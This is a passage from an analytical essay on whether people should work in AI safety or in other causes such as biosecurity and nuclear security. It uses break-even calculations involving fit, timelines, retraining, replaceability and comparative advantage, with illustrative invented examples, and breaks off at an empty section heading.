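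The microbiologist may also be able to start the AI job at once and do it less well. Suppose her fit in AI safety is 0.75 if she starts now and 1.5 after two years of retraining. The table counts her work in years of an average worker's output in each cause, so the AI figures still have to be multiplied by G. She breaks even when G equals the biosecurity figure divided by the larger of the two AI figures.

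| Years left | Biosecurity | AI safety, starting now | AI safety, retraining first | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 15 | 27 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 4 |

On these illustrative figures, retraining is worthwhile only if she has more than four years left. With 20 years, retraining nearly halves her break-even point, because she has time to become good at the new job and then use what she has learned. With three years, she would do better to start immediately in either cause, so her original relative fit of 4 applies.

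If AI timelines are short, meaning that very capable AI will arrive soon, people may have fewer years to contribute to either cause. If such systems take over most research or settle humanity's future within a few years, skills learned afterwards may come too late. 80,000 Hours now favours 2030 to 2035 for the arrival of AGI, which is roughly three to nine years from late 2026, so two years of retraining would take about a fifth to two-thirds of the remaining time.

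Short timelines also raise the stakes of AI work, and so raise G, because they put more of the AI risk into the next few years, leave fewer years in which a pandemic could strike first, and give others less time to do the work. The post on longtermists gives the expected arrival of very capable AI before 2030 as a reason to work on AI. This argument is sound about G, but it leaves out the rise in the break-even point for people who would have to retrain.

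Which effect is larger depends on the person. Cutting the time left from 20 years to 3 multiplies the break-even point by 2.7 for the biologist who can do nothing useful in AI without retraining, and by 1.8 for the microbiologist. If the shorter timeline doubles G, it strengthens the biologist's case for staying and slightly weakens the microbiologist's. If it multiplies G by 5, both have more reason to move than before.

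The calculation treats every year as equally valuable. Later years would matter more if the most important decisions about AI come just before the most capable systems do. If half of the good that could be done in a three-year period fell in the third year, a person who retrained for the first two would lose half of the value instead of two-thirds, and the multiplier would be 2 instead of 3. The multiplier would be above 3 if standards and institutions set up this year shape everything later, because a newcomer would miss the best opportunities while studying.

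Short timelines strengthen the case for AI for someone who already has AI safety skills, because they raise G and the person doesn't need to retrain. A student who would need two years of training for either cause loses the same share of the available time in both, so the training time cancels out of the comparison, just as general ability does. Only people already skilled in another cause have to weigh the higher stakes of AI work against the years they would spend learning to do it.

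## Replaceability and comparative advantage

The break-even rule counts everything a person produces in a job as their impact. If someone else would have taken the job and done it nearly as well, most of that output would have existed anyway. Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work, can therefore reverse the choice between two causes even when the cause gap and the person's fit stay the same.

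Suppose an engineer has an offer in each cause. The AI safety post would yield 100 units of good with her in it and 90 with the runner-up. The biosecurity post would yield 15 with her in it and would otherwise stay empty. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Her choice | AI safety post | Biosecurity post | Runner-up's other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 90 | 15 | none | 105 |
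| AI safety, if the runner-up has nothing else useful to do | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AI safety, if the runner-up has other useful work | 100 | 0 | 40 | 140 |

She would produce nearly seven times as much in the AI post as in the biosecurity post. But AI safety would lose only 10 without her, so if the runner-up has nothing else useful to do, their combined output is higher when she takes the biosecurity post (105 versus 100). If the runner-up would otherwise do useful work worth 40, their combined output is higher when she takes the AI post (140 versus 105). The AI post is the better choice for her whenever the runner-up's other work is worth more than 5.

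Someone else might have done the runner-up's other work. Suppose a third candidate would do it nearly as well, producing 35 units, and would otherwise do nothing useful. The total is then 140 whichever job the engineer takes, since 90 + 15 + 35 = 140. The runner-up's alternative could also be harmful. If he would otherwise help a company build dangerous AI systems, doing 20 units of harm, the total with the engineer in AI safety would fall to 80.

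The good a person adds by taking a post is:

their output − p × (runner-up's output − good the runner-up would do elsewhere)

Here p is the chance that the AI employer would have hired the runner-up. If the runner-up has no other useful work, the engineer should choose biosecurity only if p is above about 94%. A chance of about 6% that the AI post would stay empty is therefore enough to make it the better choice.

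The microbiologist has a fit of 3 in biosecurity and 0.75 in AI safety, so her break-even point was 4. Suppose the runners-up have a fit of 2.5 for the biosecurity post and 0.7 for the AI post. The table gives her corrected break-even point, which is the good she would add in biosecurity divided by the good she would add in AI safety, each measured in average workers.

| Posts that someone else would fill | Break-even point if runners-up do nothing else useful | Break-even point if they do half as much good elsewhere in the same cause |
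|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Only the AI safety post | 60 | 7.5 |
| Only the biosecurity post | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Both | 10 | 4.4 |

If runners-up have nothing else useful to do, replaceability matters far more than her fit. If they do half as much good elsewhere, replaceability roughly doubles or halves her break-even point when only one post has a runner-up, and has little effect when both do. The simple rule is therefore a reasonable approximation in a field where good people who miss out on one job soon find another.

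### How good the runner-up is

80,000 Hours once emphasised replaceability, using the example of a surgeon who saves 100 lives but whose true impact is smaller because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. It later stood by the basic argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, but apologised for having sometimes presented it too simply. It worried that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own.

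It gave three reasons why a worker's true impact may be close to their apparent impact: the employer might find nobody else at the same salary, the top candidate is often much better than the next, and the runner-up is free to work elsewhere. It also rejected replaceability as an excuse for taking a harmful job, because if half the harm would have happened anyway, the worker still causes the other half.

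Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* surveyed 25 people attending a meeting for organisations that support the effective altruism movement. They estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second-choice candidate instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty.

| Average compensation needed | Junior post | Senior post |
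|---|---|---|
| Second choice instead of first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Empty post instead of first choice | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

On these averages, the runner-up provides about two-thirds of the first choice's value, but the averages give most weight to the highest valuations. The median ratio between the two answers was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, which suggests that the runner-up more typically provides 75–80% of that value.

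The example assumed that the engineer's runner-up would provide 90% of her value in the AI post. If he provided only 67% to 80%, the total with her in biosecurity would be 82 to 95, and she should take the AI post even if he had nothing else to do. The answer changes at 85%.

These are rough guesses about hiring in a different kind of organisation. Respondents found the questions hard, and their valuations typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Employers may also overrate their first choice, since they have just chosen that person and can't observe how the runner-up would have done.

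The model of predicted output gives a smaller difference for large hiring rounds. In illustrative calculations using the spread of scientists' career citations (σ = 0.87) and a predictor that correlates with output at 0.5, the best of 10 applicants can typically expect to produce 26% more than the second-best. The advantage falls to 17% with 100 applicants and 14% with 500, because a larger pool has more people near the top. The runner-up among 500 would provide about 88% of the first choice's value, so the engineer should narrowly prefer biosecurity if he has nothing else useful to do.

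It is harder to find out what runners-up do next. High Impact Professionals, which runs a directory of people looking for high-impact jobs, lets employers invite their rejected finalists to join it. By 2025, more than 200 finalists from over 40 organisations had joined this way, but the group had not heard of any hires through the feature. Most of these finalists had joined only that year, and the group often hears about hires months or years later. Some finalists may also have found work in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that strong runners-up fail to find high-impact work.

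### Many applicants and empty posts

Pivotal, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, says that programmes like its own accept 1–5% of applicants and that it accepts around 3%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and funders have written about hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but that many of them also accept fewer people than they have room for.

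A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the successful applicants are replaceable. If a programme has 30 places and only 25 applicants meet its standard, a 26th good applicant displaces nobody. If 60 applicants meet the standard, a good applicant who gets in takes a place from someone nearly as good.

The number of suitable people left over is more informative than the number of applicants. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives both for MATS, a larger AI safety fellowship. For the summer 2026 programme, 2,203 people applied and mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list, one for every two offers.

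Of the applicants interested in theory, 36 received offers and 39 went on the waiting list. Of those interested in technical governance, 20 received offers and only 5 went on the list. (Applicants could choose several subjects, so the groups overlap.) Someone who turned down a theory place would therefore have been easier to replace than someone who turned down a technical governance place, although fewer than a tenth of applicants in either group got an offer.

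Paid jobs vary just as much. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000–2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as 80,000 Hours thinks work on alignment and control. Many of these fellows are junior and need supervision from experienced researchers, who are scarce. Generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, though the review describes this evidence as anecdotal.

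Some jobs have no runner-up. Jake Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, recalls being told he was the only candidate left for his job as an AI safety grantmaker. He thought that if someone turned down an offer in the next hiring round, the most likely result would be one fewer hire. His team had roughly tripled in size in a year, and its grants had grown about as fast with no obvious fall in quality, which suggests that each new grantmaker added to the total. Mendel was recruiting when he wrote this, so he had a reason to stress how much each applicant mattered. But his account of his own hiring is specific, and an employer with plenty of good candidates would have little need to argue this.

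Some people who recommend biosecurity to generalists, as Cotra does, report a shortage of project leaders, so the field may have more posts like Mendel's. But they don't say how many people apply or how many want to design early-warning systems. Of her two offers, the junior AI post is probably easier to fill, because many fellows are looking for a first job.

### Carlie and Dave

Replaceability takes the other candidates' plans as given. Comparative advantage also covers how a group should divide the work if its members can adjust to one another. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, written mainly by Benjamin Todd, explains this with an example of two people who could each do research or outreach.

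| Units of impact | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

With unlimited places, both should do outreach, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11. Each can choose the job where they would do more good without knowing anything about the other.

Now suppose a second person in either job adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, it is 4 + 2 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would do four times as much good in outreach if the place were free. Carlie would do 5 units less good in research than in outreach, while Dave would do only 3 units less.

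The same numbers can describe a choice between causes if research stands for biosecurity, outreach stands for AI safety, and the units already account for the difference between the causes. Considered separately, both people would do more good in AI safety. But if each cause has one vacancy, Carlie should take the AI safety post and Dave the biosecurity post.

This sends Dave to the cause where his fit is worse, since he is 57% as productive as Carlie in AI safety but only 50% as productive in biosecurity. But fit is a comparison between people in the same job, and it doesn't depend on how many posts there are. Once Carlie has the AI safety post, Dave can either add 1 unit in biosecurity or add nothing.

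The example also shows a limit of the break-even rule. Carlie's output in biosecurity is 2/7 of her output in AI safety, and Dave's is 1/4, so Carlie has the higher relative fit for biosecurity whatever the value of G. But if the group sent her there on that basis, it would get 6 units instead of 8. When the number of posts is fixed, the group should compare how many units it would lose by moving each person, rather than the ratio of each person's output in one cause to their output in the other. A very productive person may belong in the post with more at stake even if their relative fit favours the other cause.

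The answer also depends on how the two kinds of work combine. In an appendix, 80,000 Hours multiplies the research score by the outreach score, as one might if each kind of work were useless without the other. It finds that Carlie should still do outreach, since the total is 7 × 1 = 7 with Carlie in outreach and 2 × 3 = 6 with Carlie in research. But it has changed Dave's outreach score from 4 to 3. With the original score, the total with Carlie in research is 2 × 4 = 8, so Carlie should do research.

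For AI safety and biosecurity, adding people's contributions is a better approximation than multiplying them. The chance of surviving both risks is the product of the chances of surviving each, but one person changes either chance so little that people's contributions nearly add up. Multiplying suits jobs inside one organisation, such as running events and marketing them, where neither is useful without the other.

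### When comparative advantage matters

Carlie and Dave need to coordinate only because a second person in the same job is less valuable than the first. If being second halved Dave's output in AI safety, he would still add 2 units there, compared with 1 in biosecurity, so both should work on AI safety. He should move to biosecurity only if being second would reduce his output in AI safety by more than three-quarters.

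An entire cause rarely fills up that fast. If returns are logarithmic, adding one person to a field of 1,000 makes the next person's contribution about 0.1% less valuable. For this reason, 80,000 Hours suspects that comparative advantage matters less in large populations than in small teams. It is more useful for deciding which of two people should fill a particular job than which cause should get the next thousand people.

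Complementary roles can have the same effect even when the number of places isn't fixed. 80,000 Hours imagines 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each can either do direct work, which costs $2 per person, or earn money to pay for it.

| Each person | Value of direct work | Donations if earning |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

If all the Daves earn money, they raise $60, which pays for 30 Carlies to produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, they raise $80, which pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, but these 40 people produce only 60 units. The Daves should therefore earn the money, even though each Carlie would earn twice as much.

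Comparative advantage also matters more when a group's skills don't match its needs. If half the jobs are in research and half in operations, but 70% of the members are better at research, some of those members should work in operations. 80,000 Hours thinks the effective altruism movement has many philosophers, mathematicians and software engineers compared with the wider population. A programmer who is excellent by ordinary standards may be easy to replace within the movement.

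A biologist is probably harder to replace. Greg Lewis qualified as a doctor before concluding that he could do more good outside clinical medicine. He chose to research biological risks partly because few other researchers in the movement had medical training, and work on pandemics needs connections with public health. The microbiologist could make the same argument for biosecurity, though many of the other applicants for the post will also be biologists.

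Finally, people have to respond to one another's choices. Suppose Dave holds the only AI safety post and will stay there whatever Carlie does. She would add nothing in AI safety and 2 units in biosecurity, so she should choose biosecurity. Their total would be 4 + 2 = 6, less than the 8 they could have had, but the best she can do given his choice.

Whether Carlie should defer to Dave depends on whether he already has the job or is only determined to apply for it. If the employer has not yet chosen, Carlie could win the job and produce 7 instead of his 4. Even if Dave then did nothing useful, the total would be 7, compared with 6 if she had left the job to him. If someone won't move to other work, she should defer to him only when she can't take the job from him or when he would do serious harm elsewhere.

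How well people respond depends on whether they know which jobs need filling, will act on that knowledge, and agree about what is best. Disagreement especially hinders moves between existential risk causes. Someone who thinks G is 100 will not leave AI safety just because a slightly better candidate has arrived, and someone who doubts that AI is dangerous will not move into it to fill a vacancy.

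### The 50/30/20 portfolio

Across a whole community, 80,000 Hours suggests that perhaps 50% of people should work on the top issues, 30% on secondary issues, and 20% on more than 30 other promising ones. One reason is diminishing returns, since each issue tends to have a couple of especially good opportunities a year, which somebody should be ready to take. People spread over many issues may also discover that one of them should be ranked higher, build expertise in case priorities change, and meet others who want to help.

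The portfolio is little help to the microbiologist. 80,000 Hours puts both AI and engineered pandemics among its top issues, so she would belong to the 50% in either job. The percentages are also targets for a group, so a person who accepts them still has to know how many people already work on each issue. If 70% already worked on the top ones, the next person should usually go elsewhere.

Rethink Priorities asked its respondents about the two causes separately. On average, they would give 26.8% of the movement's money to AI safety and 8.2% to biosecurity, a ratio of about 3.3. If returns are logarithmic, the best split is proportional to the size of each risk times its tractability, and at that split another dollar does equal good in either cause. So respondents can think AI safety deserves about three times as much as biosecurity and still expect the cause gap to close once it gets that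 much. This inference is illustrative and ignores money from outside the movement. Respondents' answers also varied widely, from about 5% to 45% for AI safety alone.

### Asking the people who hire

One objection to relying on comparative advantage is that individuals know too little about the labour pool. The microbiologist can judge her own record, but she doesn't know who else has applied for either post, how good they are, or what they would do if she were hired instead. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that comparative advantage is harder to judge than fit, because it depends on how well other people would do in all of one's options. It advises people to start with the job they would choose for doing the most good if they set coordination aside, and to adjust only as far as the evidence about others allows.

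Sometimes the evidence is easy to get. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague, Matt, each considered running the organisation or earning money to fund it and other projects. They compared the two arrangements and concluded that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more. Todd became chief executive, even though he might have done more good by earning money if he had been choosing alone.

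Applicants who don't know their rivals can follow 80,000 Hours' suggestion and ask a hiring manager how much impact they would have in the post and how much the other candidates would have. To get a number, they can ask how large a yearly donation the organisation would accept in place of their work. They should then ask what the other candidates would do if not hired. In the engineer's case, the answers to the earlier questions would favour biosecurity, but learning that the runner-up had other work worth 40 would reverse the choice.

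*Replaceability concerns and possible responses* also recommends talking to hiring managers, and argues that those at effective altruist organisations understand the concern and probably won't hold it against an applicant. Mendel went further and invited applicants to say on the form that they would drop out if his team had enough other good candidates. This lets people apply without first guessing how replaceable they are.

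Hiring managers know how their finalists compare but often don't know what the finalists would do next, and a manager who badly wants someone to accept may exaggerate how far ahead of the others that person is. The microbiologist would learn more by asking both institutes what they did the last time their first choice said no. An institute can probably spare her if it hired the runner-up within a week, but probably not if it left the post empty for a year.

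## How large the gap must be before fit stops mattering

How often fit should override the cause gap depends on how many people have a relative fit above G. If almost nobody does, advisers could reasonably recommend AI safety to everyone. If a fifth of people do, that advice would be wrong for a fifth of those who follow it.

### The share of people who belong in the other cause

Consider people with no prior commitment to either cause, such as most new graduates. Assume that the logarithm of their relative fit follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. A mean of zero gives the middle person a relative fit of 1, so half the group would be better suited to AI safety and half to the other cause. The spread, s, is larger when output is more uneven and easier to predict, and smaller when more ability carries over between causes. The share who would do more good in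 the other cause is:

share = Φ(−ln G ÷ s)

Here ln G is the natural logarithm of the cause gap, and Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above the middle. Dividing ln G by s gives the number of standard deviations above the middle a person's relative fit must be to make up for the gap. The formula gives the share of people who are at least that far above the middle. If G is 3 and s is 0.64, the required distance is 1.10 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.7 standard deviations, and about 4% of a bell curve lies above that point.

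The shares below are illustrative. A dash means fewer than one person in a million.

| Type of work | s | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 30 | G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jobs | 0.3 | 1% | 0.01% | – | – | – |
| Research as uneven as career citations | 0.44 | 6% | 0.6% | – | – | – |
| Research where the top 10% produce half | 0.64 | 14% | 4% | 0.02% | – | – |
| Start-ups | 1.6 | 33% | 25% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

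The share falls quickly because each doubling of G adds the same number of standard deviations, and the tail of a bell curve thins out fast. When s is 0.64, the share drops from 14% at a gap of 2 to 1.5% at 4 and 0.06% at 8.

All four rows are based on two assumed correlations of 0.5, one between a predictor and output and the other between predicted fit in the two causes. The row for ordinary jobs overstates how much fit matters, because the spreads that Hunter and colleagues measured in high-complexity jobs imply an s of only about 0.22. At that s, about one person in 1,000 should choose the other cause when G is 2.

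The figures in the start-up row are probably too high as well. A founder who can raise money and hire good people could do so in either cause, so fit should carry over more than assumed in the table. If the correlation in fit between the causes were 0.9, the share at a gap of 10 would fall from 7.5% to under 0.1%.

Founders can estimate their relative fit more directly. 80,000 Hours says that where success is most uneven, a person can roughly ignore middling outcomes and multiply the value of an outsized success by its probability. A founder with a 2% chance of an outsized success in biosecurity and a 0.5% chance of an equally large one in AI safety would have a relative fit of 4 for biosecurity. However, hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance in advance.

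The total good at stake shrinks even faster than the share of people. Suppose everyone in the third row chose the cause where they would do more good, instead of all going into AI safety. On the same assumptions, the group would do about 25% more good if G were 1, 3% more if G were 2, and 0.6% more if G were 3. Many of the people who chose the other cause would gain only a little by it. (This assumes that G stays the same however many people move.)

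### Why there is no single threshold

The share falls gradually, so any cut-off is a convention. One reasonable cut-off is that fit stops mattering for a group once fewer than 1 in 100 of its members should choose the other cause. The table also gives the gap at which 1 in 20 still should.

| Group | G at which 1 in 20 should choose the other cause | G at which 1 in 100 should |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted, ordinary jobs (s = 0.3) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
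| Uncommitted, research (s = 0.64) | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Uncommitted, start-ups (s = 1.6) | 14 | 41 |
| Established researchers in the other cause (s = 0.64) | 8.6 | 13 |

The last row is different because established specialists don't start from a mean of zero. The median virologist's relative fit for biosecurity is well above 1. The row uses 3 for this, in line with the penalty Hill and colleagues found, though that is probably too high for the long run.

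Multiplying everyone's relative fit by 3 has the same effect as dividing the gap G by 3. About 1 in 6,000 virologists facing a gap of 30 should therefore stay in biosecurity, the same proportion as uncommitted researchers who should choose it when facing a gap of 10.

The difference between uncommitted and established researchers makes the choice of a doctorate unusually important. If G is 6, only about one in 400 researchers who have not yet specialised should choose biosecurity. Ten or fifteen years later, about 14% of virologists should stay in biosecurity, because they would lose so much by leaving.

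In *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact*, 80,000 Hours tells people under about 30 that they usually don't need to settle on a problem yet and can build career capital first. But it advises them to think harder about the problem before making a big commitment to one issue or track, such as a specialised PhD or medicine. This exception makes sense, since a specialised doctorate is largely what raises relative fit from near 1 to 2 or 3.

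Even the right row is of little use to someone who already knows her relative fit. Only one person in 70 may share it, but that doesn't affect what she should do. Her threshold is her own break-even point, corrected for her particular post, retraining and replaceability.

### Three invented people

The three people in this table are invented, and so are all their numbers. Each has ten years of useful work left. Their break-even points come from multiplying four factors:

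break-even point = relative fit × influence of the post × retraining × replaceability

The influence of the post is relative to a typical post in the same cause, and the AI safety posts are all typical. Retraining adjusts for the years spent learning AI safety work. Replaceability is the share of the person's output in the other cause that would be lost without them, divided by the same share in AI safety.

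| | Graduate generalist | Mid-career virologist | Senior nuclear official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other cause | Biosecurity | Biosecurity | Nuclear security |
| Fit in the other cause | 1.1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fit in AI safety | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Relative fit | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Influence of the post | × 1 | × 1 | × 5 |
| Retraining | × 1 | × 1.25 | × 1.11 |
| Replaceability | × 1.33 | × 1.17 | × 0.83 |
| Should choose AI safety if G is above | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.3 |

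All three face the same competition in AI safety. The runner-up is as good as they are, has an 80% chance of getting the job if they decline it, and would otherwise do half as much good elsewhere in the field. Each of them would therefore add 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of their output by taking the job.

The forum post *New talent is coming to AI safety* gives some support for these assumptions. It draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and 7 with organisation leaders and people who help fill jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects role, and one interviewee routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who immediately looked qualified to advance. With that many good candidates, the runner-up could easily be as good as the first choice.

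Interviewees also described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire, so the runner-up might not get the job. Five of the 18 professionals had focused on building something independently, which suggests that some unsuccessful candidates find other useful work. However, the sample is small, and most of them came to the interviewers through an earlier article about the same problems, so they may have had more trouble than usual.

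### The graduate generalist

The graduate has an engineering degree and is good at writing and organising. She would be average in AI safety and slightly better than average in biosecurity. Benjamin Todd said in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours that work on pandemics mainly requires company-building and engineering skills, so her lack of a biology degree may not hold her back. She would need a few months of reading for either cause, so reading time does not affect the comparison.

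Replaceability affects her choice more than fit does. Suppose biosecurity is short of people who can run projects, and if she declined, the employer would have only a 40% chance of hiring someone equally good. She would then add 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of her output there, compared with 60% in AI safety. This raises her break-even point from 1.1 to about 1.5.

It would rise to 3.3 if the runners-up in both causes had nothing else useful to do, because she would then add 60% of her output in biosecurity but only 20% in AI safety.

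Her first job in biosecurity may be hard to get, though. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* describes the field as unusually welcoming to entrepreneurial people but geared towards mid-career and senior professionals. If she needed a year to find a biosecurity job and could start in AI safety at once, her break-even point would fall from 1.5 to 1.3.

Her motivation could also change the answer. In 80,000 Hours' *Why many people underrate investigating the problem they work on*, an adviser recalls people who took jobs in an area because they had heard it was important, then found it hard to believe in their organisation's approach. If the graduate is relying on other people's opinion that AI is dangerous, her fit in AI safety might turn out to be 0.8 instead of 1, which would make the break-even point 1.8.

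### The mid-career virologist

The virologist has run a laboratory for ten years. He would be twice as productive as the average person in the biosecurity post he has been offered. After two years of retraining, he would be 80% as productive as the average person in AI safety. His relative fit for biosecurity is 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5, and losing two of his ten years to retraining multiplies it by 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25.

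The runner-up for the biosecurity post is 75% as good as he is, would do half as much good elsewhere in the field, and has an 80% chance of getting the job if he declines. In biosecurity he would therefore add 1 − 0.8 × 0.375 = 70% of his output, compared with 60% in AI safety. That brings his break-even point to 3.6.

The virologist may need less than two years of retraining. Todd said he had seen people make quite dramatic career changes into AI work within months. If three months were enough, the virologist's break-even point would fall to 3.0.

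The professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* took longer. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on courses, applications, fellowships and similar activities. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Todd also acknowledged that many of these jobs are very competitive, so the virologist should count the time spent looking for a job as well as the time spent training.

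If he had only three years of useful work left and moved to AI, he would do better to start the job immediately than to retrain first. If starting untrained halved his fit for the job to 0.4, his break-even point would be 5.8, so short timelines would give him more reason to stay in biosecurity unless they also raised G by more than 60%.

Todd's description of pandemic work weakens the virologist's case for staying. The virologist's fit of 2 applies to jobs that need a virologist. If the best biosecurity job he could get were managing a stockpile of masks, he might be only average at it, and his break-even point would fall to 1.8. He should therefore estimate his fit from the duties of the specific job, because virology is of little use in many biosecurity jobs.

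### The senior nuclear official

The official has spent 20 years in government and helps set her country's nuclear policy. An average person in her post would have five times the influence of somebody in a typical nuclear security job. She is 1.6 times as productive as the others likely to hold the post. After a year of learning AI policy, she would be 80% as productive as the average person in that field.

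Todd suggested that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position might be able to help 10 or even 100 times more than a new graduate. The official's factor of five is smaller because it compares her post with a typical job in nuclear security, and people in those jobs usually already have some work experience.

Her department would certainly replace her. If her successor would reduce nuclear risk half as much as she does, and would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to existential risk, she adds 50% of her output in her present post and would add 60% of her output in AI safety. Multiplying the factors gives 2 × 5 × 1.11 × 0.83, or about 9.3.

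Her break-even point depends heavily on her successor. If the successor would do 90% as well, it would fall to 1.9, and she should leave for almost any cause gap above 2. If the successor would do only 10% as well, perhaps because they don't think nuclear war is likely enough to worry about, the break-even point would rise to 17. She may be able to judge which case is more realistic from how her department usually fills senior posts.

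She would also be much freer to move if she could keep her rank. If she had five times the influence of a typical AI policy worker, her break-even point would be 1.9 again. Benjamin Hilton, a guest on Clearer Thinking, described getting large institutions to function as a skill in its own right, and that skill applies to AI policy as well as nuclear policy.

Organisations outside government may not give her credit for it. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked in public health for over 20 years, mostly for governments. They said they had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety.

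A transfer inside government might avoid that problem. 80,000 Hours says many people in government are fairly free to choose which policy areas they work on. Its example is Clíodhna, who worked in health policy and moved to the overlap between AI and health after learning about AI alignment. The official could look for a similar overlap, such as the use of AI systems in nuclear command, before giving up a post that took her 20 years to reach.

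### Comparing the results with advisers' rules of thumb

80,000 Hours often advises biologists to choose pandemics over AI. For the virologist, this advice is right if G is below 3.6. The plausible range of G for well-targeted biosecurity work is about 1 to 10, so he could reasonably choose either cause. A biology student's break-even point is closer to the graduate's 1.5, so the advice is right for her only if G is near the bottom of that range.

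Greg Lewis made a choice like the virologist's even though, according to 80,000 Hours, he thinks AI risk is probably the most pressing problem in the world. His choice is consistent with that ranking if he thinks the gap between the causes is smaller than his own break-even point, but it would be hard to reconcile with a gap of 100.

If the gap is 10, 80,000 Hours' advice to test one's fit for a top-tier issue before settling for a second-tier one is too cautious for most people. The graduate, the virologist and nearly every uncommitted researcher should move to AI safety without waiting for better evidence about their fit. Only the official is close enough to her break-even point to need a test.

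Testing his fit is more useful to the virologist if G is about 3 or 4, because a small change in his estimate would then reverse his decision. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with an hour or two of reading, then talking to people in the field, then doing a project of one to four weeks before taking on anything that lasts months. A four-week project would take less than 1% of his ten years.

80,000 Hours also says that moving to a problem 100 or even 1,000 times more pressing can easily be worth retraining or accepting a junior role. At a gap of 100, the graduate would do about 68 times as much good in AI safety, the virologist 27 times and the official 11 times. At a gap of 3, however, the virologist would do about a fifth less good by moving, and the official about two-thirds less.

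Hilton advised letting fit decide between problems that are all near the top of the list. For uncommitted people, this works only when the problems are within a factor of about two of each other. At a factor of three, fit should override the ranking for just 4% of people in research and almost nobody in an ordinary job. Established specialists can follow his advice across wider gaps.

Ajeya Cotra's advice to generalists to move to biosecurity is plausible even if G is slightly above 1. If G is 1.25, the value given by the midpoints of her risk estimates, 23% of people in ordinary jobs and 36% of those in research would do more good in biosecurity. If biosecurity were also twice as tractable, G would be about 0.63, and the shares would rise to 94% and 77%. The rise is larger in ordinary jobs because people there differ so little in relative fit that nearly all of them should switch causes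 when G falls below 1.

### Which input moves the threshold most

For uncommitted people, the type of work makes the largest difference. The table starts from research, which has a threshold of 4.4, and changes one input at a time. At any gap above the threshold, fewer than 1 in 100 people should choose the other cause.

| Input | Range | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of output (σ) | 0.45 to 3.2 | 1.7 to 41 |
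| Correlation of the predictor with output (r) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.4 to 8.0 |
| Correlation of fit between the causes (ρ) | 0.9 to 0 | 1.9 to 8.2 |

The upper end of the range for σ comes from start-ups. Without them, σ would range from 0.45 in complex ordinary jobs to 1.28 in the most uneven research, and the threshold would range from 1.7 to 4.4. The correlation of fit between the causes would then matter most. An uncommitted researcher should therefore find out how much the work in the two causes overlaps before estimating how exceptional she might be.

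For the official, fit matters less than her post. Doubling her relative fit from 2 to 4 would double her break-even point, but the break-even point would be nine times higher if her successor would do 10% as well as she does rather than 90%. Losing her rank in a move multiplies it by five. She can probably learn more about her best choice by finding out who would succeed her and which AI posts would recognise her seniority than by assessing her talents further.

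## How robust the answer is

The break-even rule compares relative fit with the cause gap, and for most people both numbers are guesses. Suppose someone estimates that the cause gap, G, is 10 and that her relative fit for biosecurity is 5. These estimates imply that she would do twice as much good in AI safety, but that answer can reverse once she accounts for how wrong each guess might be.

### The optimizer's curse

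*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people pick the option with the highest estimate, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Errors go in both directions, but an option is more likely to come top if someone has overrated it.

If three options are equally good, the highest estimate will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 options, the average is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post by lukeprog. The overestimate shrinks when one option really is better. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

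AI safety came top of a long list of problems, so estimates of its value are probably somewhat too high for this reason alone. Estimates of fit have the same problem. Suppose a person would be equally good at ten jobs, but her guesses about her fit are typically off by a factor of 1.5. She will overrate her fit for the job that looks best by a factor of about 1.9. (This calculation is illustrative.)

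The curse also biases the choice towards options that are hard to evaluate. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable programmes. Half were speculative, with estimation errors four times as large as those of the others, but they were no better on average. Picking the programme with the highest estimate meant picking a speculative one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

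### Shrinking both estimates

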